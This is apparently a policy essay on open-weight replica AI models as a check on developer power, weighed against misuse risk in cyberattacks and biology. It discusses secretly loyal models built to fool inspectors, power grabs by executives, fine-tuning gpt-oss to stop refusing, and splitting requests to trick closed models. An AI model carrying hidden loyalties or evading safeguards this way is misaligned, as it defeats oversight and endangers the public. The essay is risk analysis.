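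Six people can't follow everything that happens at a large company, and an agreed scope may not cover what a chief executive does alone with an unreleased model. METR was also looking mainly for models that misbehave by accident, whereas someone who builds in a secret loyalty would be trying to fool the inspectors. The companies chose to let the evaluators in, so an executive planning to seize power would have an obvious reason to narrow their access first. Narrower access would at least be a warning sign, if the inspectors were free to talk about it.

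Replicas could make inspectors, who have access that outsiders lack, more effective. Auditors will increasingly need AI to read millions of lines of code and logs. If they use the developer's own model, it might hide its loyalty to the developer. An independent replica, even one some months behind, avoids that problem because the developer hasn't had a chance to corrupt it. Wheeler used a second compiler for the same reason.

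### When the state holds the weights

With singular loyalty, there is nothing hidden to detect, because everyone can see that the robots obey the president. A downloaded model doesn't give the president's opponents any robots. Forethought instead recommends rules under which armies should use AI that refuses illegal orders, divide command among many people and buy from several suppliers. It warns that having several suppliers offers little protection if they all used the same company's AI to design their systems. Replicas can help by giving an army more models to choose from, provided that it will accept some that aren't quite the best.

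But open weights can also remove a restraint on the state, as a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wouldn't let the American military use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) recounts that the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026 and excluded it from government contracts. Anthropic challenged the designation in court on 9 March.

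Grogan argues that open-weight models give a government the control it wanted, because no company can cancel its access or enforce conditions of use. Such models protect a hospital from an AI company, and they give an intelligence agency the same independence.

This weakens technically enforced terms of service, which Forethought lists among the safeguards that a leader can't remove alone. That is true only while the government has no good enough model of its own. A licence might still forbid some uses, but a company would have trouble enforcing it against an army that runs the model on secret computers.

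A replica doesn't have to be close to the frontier to be useful for surveillance. A government that wanted a model to read 1,000 tokens a day from each of 100 million people would need to process 100 billion tokens a day. At $0.23 per million tokens, the average price of open models on OpenRouter in 2025, this would cost $23,000 a day, or about $8.4 million a year. A year-old model could probably sort messages well enough to pick out a president's critics. So a lag that puts citizens at a serious disadvantage to someone with exclusive access to the best AI would barely hinder a government that wanted to spy on them.

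A rich government can get around a developer's conditions without open weights, by paying for its own model or finding another closed developer that accepts its terms. Open weights matter more to governments that could do neither. They also make it harder for developers to insist on their conditions, because a government no longer loses much when a developer refuses it.

Many people would be glad to see the developer lose its veto. Voters didn't choose Anthropic's executives, and a company that can decide how an army uses its tools has a kind of political power. If courts and legislators are doing their job, they are better placed than a software supplier to decide what the army may do. Forethought is concerned about the times when they aren't doing it. Coups have often depended on whether soldiers and officials would obey, and a supplier's refusal may matter more as AI takes over their work.

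A law against mass surveillance would apply whichever model the government used, so unlike Anthropic's terms, it would still bind the government after a switch to open weights. Enforcing the law would still require someone able to find out that the government was breaking it.

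## How much misuse risk replicas add, and what limits it

Open weights let criminals, as well as governments, avoid a developer's conditions. But some criminals would have managed nearly as well without the model, so counting every crime that involves an open model would overstate how much replicas harm the public.

The usual measure is marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, other open models, ordinary software and public information. Suppose criminals use open-weight models in 600 attacks a month. If they would still carry out 450 of those attacks without the models, the marginal risk is 150 attacks a month.

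### Why marginal risk changes over time

A model that can find software flaws adds a lot of risk if it is the first of its kind that anyone can download, but little if three similar models are already available. It also adds more risk when developers of closed models get better at stopping misuse, because criminals then have fewer good alternatives.

OpenAI relied partly on this kind of comparison when it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) notes that on most biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the larger gpt-oss model. The American start-up Thinking Machines made a similar comparison for its Inkling models in July 2026. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* says that defenders already had to deal with open models that were at least as capable.

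Transformer criticises OpenAI's approach for being "based on a moving target" and lacking outside oversight. Each company compares its model with those already available, and its own release then becomes part of the next company's comparison. If each release makes attackers 5% more effective than the one before, no single release looks alarming, but ten make attackers 63% more effective. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) warns about this build-up and recommends that developers regularly review whether it should change their threshold for release. The safety organisation Concordia AI wrote the framework with Z.ai, which publishes some of the most capable open-weight models.

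A comparison with a fixed baseline, such as what attackers could do in January 2025, would show the build-up. But it would be a poor guide for a single company, because withholding its own model can't undo its rivals' releases.

### Cyberattacks

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers combine widely available hacking tools with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. Security teams originally used such tools to test their own networks. One of the tools, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October.

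The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses the attackers exploited, and said the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. But the tools work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. They are also noisy, so defenders can detect them easily, at least for now. The NCSC believes standard security practice can prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen.

So far, AI seems to have increased the number of attacks without adding new kinds. The added risk is small for a bank that updates its software promptly, but larger for a hospital with old computers and a forgotten password, because attackers can now find in minutes a mistake that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

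The NCSC mentions open models and resold access together, so its account doesn't show how many attacks open models add. Some attackers who use open models would presumably buy resold access if open models weren't available. But developers of closed models can ban the resellers' accounts, while nobody can withdraw a published model, so the share of attacks that depend on open models may grow.

Price matters too. In tests by AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, a long attempt to break into a simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek got the least far, but an attacker who doesn't care which company he breaks into may still prefer it, since he could try about 70 networks for the price of one with Claude. The models' safeguards did little to hinder these tests.

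Defenders also benefit from AI. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, as saying that people are finding and fixing flaws faster than ever. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. However, one of the NCSC's technology chiefs expects attackers to gain more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet reliable enough.

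It seems premature to say, as some commentators do, that open models have already made restrictions on closed ones pointless. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) made this argument in June, when GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model for hacking. But GLM-5.2 stalled at about step 11 of AISI's 32-step network attack, and no open model had matched Claude Mythos Preview by October.

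The next open models may add much more risk. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models recently solved the hardest hacking test AISI has built, which contained no planted flaw. On 1 December the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risks, expose less of their systems to the internet and install fixes within hours. The most capable models in AISI's tests have consistently been closed. If an open model reaches the same level in 2027, people whom closed developers would have turned away will have that ability too. The NCSC's reassurance in November concerned weaknesses that organisations already know how to fix, and it may not apply to a model that can find new ones.

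### Biological weapons

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025. The companies' tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models now outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting failed experiments. It puts their lead at up to 60% on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology.

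In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to measure how much misuse risk an open-weight model adds. They imagined an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing dangerous requests, then gave it a web browser and made it as good at biology as they could.

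They compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk level. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3 on three and one point better on the fourth. On tests from SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. It was still much worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability available from open models.

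The comparison with R1 probably overstates the increase, because the researchers didn't retrain R1 the way they retrained gpt-oss. The comparison with o3 may understate it, because they used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests. That version represents what an attacker might get out of o3 by tricking it or by splitting a dangerous request into harmless parts. An attacker who couldn't do either would gain more from gpt-oss than this comparison shows.

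OpenAI was also judging its own product, though few developers had published anything similar. Within weeks, according to Transformer, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. A small increase from gpt-oss in August 2025 is also weak evidence about Kimi K3, which nearly matched the leading closed models on some tests a year later.

Doing well on written questions is also different from making a virus. *Beyond the Binary* compares reports by the American National Academies and the research organisation RAND. The two organisations disagree sharply about how urgent the danger is, but both found that AI could not yet create a biological threat on its own, and that anyone using it to do so would still need considerable expertise.

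AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that governments shouldn't restrict open models without specific evidence of serious harm, and that there was little evidence at the time that catastrophic risk had increased. The argument is good for most hacking, where harm comes in many separate incidents and governments can react to the early ones. It is weaker for biology, because the first clear evidence could be a pandemic.

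### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the main safeguard left is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which is often easy to undo. Researchers are working on training that is harder to remove. According to Tse and colleagues, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such training as promising but not yet robust.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning dangerous biology. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. A program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology. For one model, they removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. For another, they used a small AI model to find the harmless documents among those flagged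 in the final stage, and kept them.

The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. It took about a day and a half on 80 chips, which would cost around $6,000 to rent at $2 an hour each. The filtered models had much less knowledge of the dangerous topics but did as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated tests. The researchers then trained them on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The models resisted learning it for up to 10,000 training steps, whereas earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred.

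The method has several known gaps:

- A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it or that it finds with a search tool. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attack that combined this with further training.
- Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as these models. Thinking Machines hopes that filtering will work, but says a capable model may be able to work out what the filter removed.
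- The 300 million tokens were only about 0.05% of what the models had already read. A rich attacker could afford far more, though he might struggle to find enough suitable text.
- The researchers measured knowledge with questions about related but harmless biology, which may not predict how much a model would help with a weapon.

Removing only some of the biology text from a model's training data may have very little effect on its biology skills. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without this reduction.

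Filtering training data probably works better for biology than for hacking. Much dangerous biology depends on specific findings in specific documents, while a model that writes good software has already learned much of what it needs to attack software. Filtering protects the public only if every developer of strong open models does it, since an attacker can choose a model whose developer didn't filter.

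For most customers, a filtered replica is as good as an unfiltered one. A hospital that wants to draft discharge letters doesn't need a model that can discuss how to alter a virus, so the developer of its current closed model still has to worry about losing the hospital as a customer. Filtering mainly hurts researchers who study dangerous diseases for good reasons, because they would still depend on closed models or on unfiltered ones that someone agreed to share with them.

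### Four ways to limit the spread

Other proposals limit who gets a replica, or when. Each weakens at least one of the five conditions that make a replica credible.

| Arrangement | Nearly as capable? | Affordable? | Soon available? | Independent? | Free to use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release after a delay | Only for work that older models do well | Yes | No | Yes, once released | Yes, once released |
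| Tiers set by tested risk | Not for the riskiest abilities | Yes | In the lower tiers | Depends on who sets the tiers | Only for approved users in the higher tiers |
| Weights held in escrow | Yes, if the deposit is up to date | Yes, if a host runs the model | Only after the trustees agree | No | Only after the trustees release it |
| Public research commons | Usually somewhat behind | Yes, while the funding lasts | Within months | Mostly | Yes, if it publishes its models |

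### Release after a delay

Open models take time to catch up, which already gives defenders a chance to prepare. A planned delay would make that time longer and more predictable. Thinking Machines suggests giving a small group access to a model first, then giving the public monitored access, and finally releasing the weights. Between the last two stages, customers could train the model for their own purposes on the developer's computers. Z.ai did something similar with GLM-5.3. Selected security partners tested the model before the public got access, and Z.ai released the weights later.

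Suppose a company launches a closed model in January 2027, and an open-weight developer has an equally capable one ready four months later. The second company can publish the weights in May 2027 or wait until January 2028, twelve months after the closed launch. Suppose also that:

- The closed model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders with early access fix 20% of the remaining ones each month.
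- Better vaccines, tests and screening of DNA orders reduce the biological danger by 2% a month.
- Closed models' time horizons (the length of task they can do) go on doubling every 5.5 months, as Mozilla estimates.
- A million users face the same costs as in the earlier example of adapting released weights, except that the lower quality of the twelve-month-old model costs each of them $150 a year instead of $50.

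| | Published after 4 months | Published after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaws that attackers could still exploit | 410 | 69 |
| Biological danger that remains | 92% | 78% |
| Latest closed models' time horizon as a multiple of the open model's | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Abuse that each user would tolerate per year | $102.50 | $202.50 |

The model released after twelve months is safer to spread, especially if the main worry is hacking. It is also a weaker check on the closed developer, which can take about twice as much from each user before it becomes worthwhile for them to leave. The delay helps much less with biology, because a whole population can't be protected with an update the way software can.

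The delay also matters more to some customers than to others. A hospital can leave as easily as before if a year-old model drafts its letters well, but a company that needs the latest model to find flaws in its own software can't. A year-old model would also be of little use to people trying to stop someone with exclusive access to the latest one from taking over a country.

Delaying the release of weights limits misuse only if every supplier does it. If a competitor publishes an equally capable model first, attackers can use that one, and the company that waited loses users. Beijing could impose a common delay on the leading Chinese developers, but the check on American companies would then depend on Beijing. For that check to work, customers would also need to know that the weights were coming. Thinking Machines says its stages don't automatically end in release, which is sensible for safety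 but gives a dissatisfied customer nothing definite to wait for.

### Tiers set by tested risk

Tse and colleagues propose using safety test results to place models in three zones that determine how widely a developer may share them. In the green zone, the risk is acceptable even if people remove the safeguards, and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer should release the model in stages or only to approved users. In the red zone, it should suspend the release. They would put an open-weight model in a stricter zone than an equally capable closed model because the open one has fewer safeguards.

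For models in between, *Beyond the Binary* suggests giving the weights only to vetted researchers, as medical databases such as the UK Biobank do with patients' data. Others could experiment with the model in a "sandbox", a controlled system that doesn't let them take a copy.

Most ordinary customers would still have alternatives to closed models, since models that draft letters or answer customers' questions would presumably fall in the green zone. But if general ability and dangerous ability rise together, the best open models would move into the higher tiers, and closed developers would face less competition for their most valuable work.

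Limiting replicas to approved users gives whoever approves them some control over who can leave the original developer. The approver would probably accept a hospital in a dispute over prices, but might reject a newspaper that the government dislikes, which may need an independent model more. Approved users can also leak the weights. If 200 organisations each had an independent 1% chance of doing so in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 87%.

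It also matters who sets the tiers, because open-weight developers have an interest in lenient ones and closed developers in strict ones. A public body with its own testers would be a better choice than either, though a government that had captured a developer could use the tiers to block that developer's rivals. *Beyond the Binary* calls for national AI safety institutes to develop common tests and thresholds, which would make it harder for one government to misuse the tiers.

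### Weights held in escrow

Companies that depend on a small software supplier sometimes require it to deposit its source code with a trustee. If the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product, the trustee gives the customers the code. A frontier developer could deposit its weights on similar terms, and a contract or law could specify which misconduct would lead to their release.

Escrow would add little misuse risk while the developer behaved well, because only the developer and the trustees would have a usable copy until the trustees released the weights. They could give the weights to a few hosting companies instead of publishing them, which would let customers leave the developer without giving everyone the model. The threat to the developer could be severe because the replica would be its own model.

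But the developer has to cooperate, and it could deposit an old model or one that differed from the model it was running for customers. The trustees could ask both models the same questions and compare the answers, though this would reveal only large differences. They would also need a new deposit every time the developer improved a model, including any it used only internally, since a plot to seize power would probably rely on one of those. Storing the weights in more places also creates more opportunities to steal them.

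Deciding when to release the weights would also be hard. A bankruptcy is easy to recognise, but a developer could argue in court for years about whether its prices were abusive, and the model might be obsolete before the case ended. A hidden loyalty would trigger a release only if somebody found it.

The trustees would need protection from pressure too. The developer could encrypt the weights and divide the key among five trustees in different countries, so that any three could unlock the file. A government that controlled two trustees could not release the weights or stop the other three from releasing them. Escrow therefore gives up independence and, in any disputed case, speed. It seems best suited to protecting customers from a bankruptcy or a sudden withdrawal.

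### A publicly funded research commons

Konwinski proposes a research commons that would let university and independent researchers do leading work without joining a private company. It would need large-scale computing, access to the best existing models and highly skilled staff. He hopes a smaller budget will push researchers to find methods that richer companies overlook.

A commons would be largely independent, but it would need access to other developers' best models, which they could withdraw. It would be weakest on capability, because keeping up is expensive. By the earlier estimates, if the leader spends $400 million on a training run, staying four months behind would require a run costing about $107 million, plus several times that amount for research and failed runs. A group of governments could afford this, but they would have to keep paying every year.

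A commons doesn't reduce misuse risk by itself. If it published every model it trained, it would be another supplier of open weights. To limit misuse, it could filter its training data, publish only the models that passed its tests, and let approved researchers study the others on its own computers.

A commons could also be useful without publishing its strongest model. It could keep a base model, a cluster and an experienced team ready, as DeepSeek did before it built R1. If a closed developer began to abuse its customers, the commons could then offer a supervised service within months. The developer would know this in advance, and criminals would have no new weights to download in the meantime.

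Such a service would need far more chips than the research did, so the commons would have to reserve them or have contracts with several cloud companies. Its customers would also depend on whoever ran it. If one government paid most of the bills, they might exchange a company's control for that government's. Funding from several countries would reduce this danger, but the funders would have to agree on when to offer the service and to whom.
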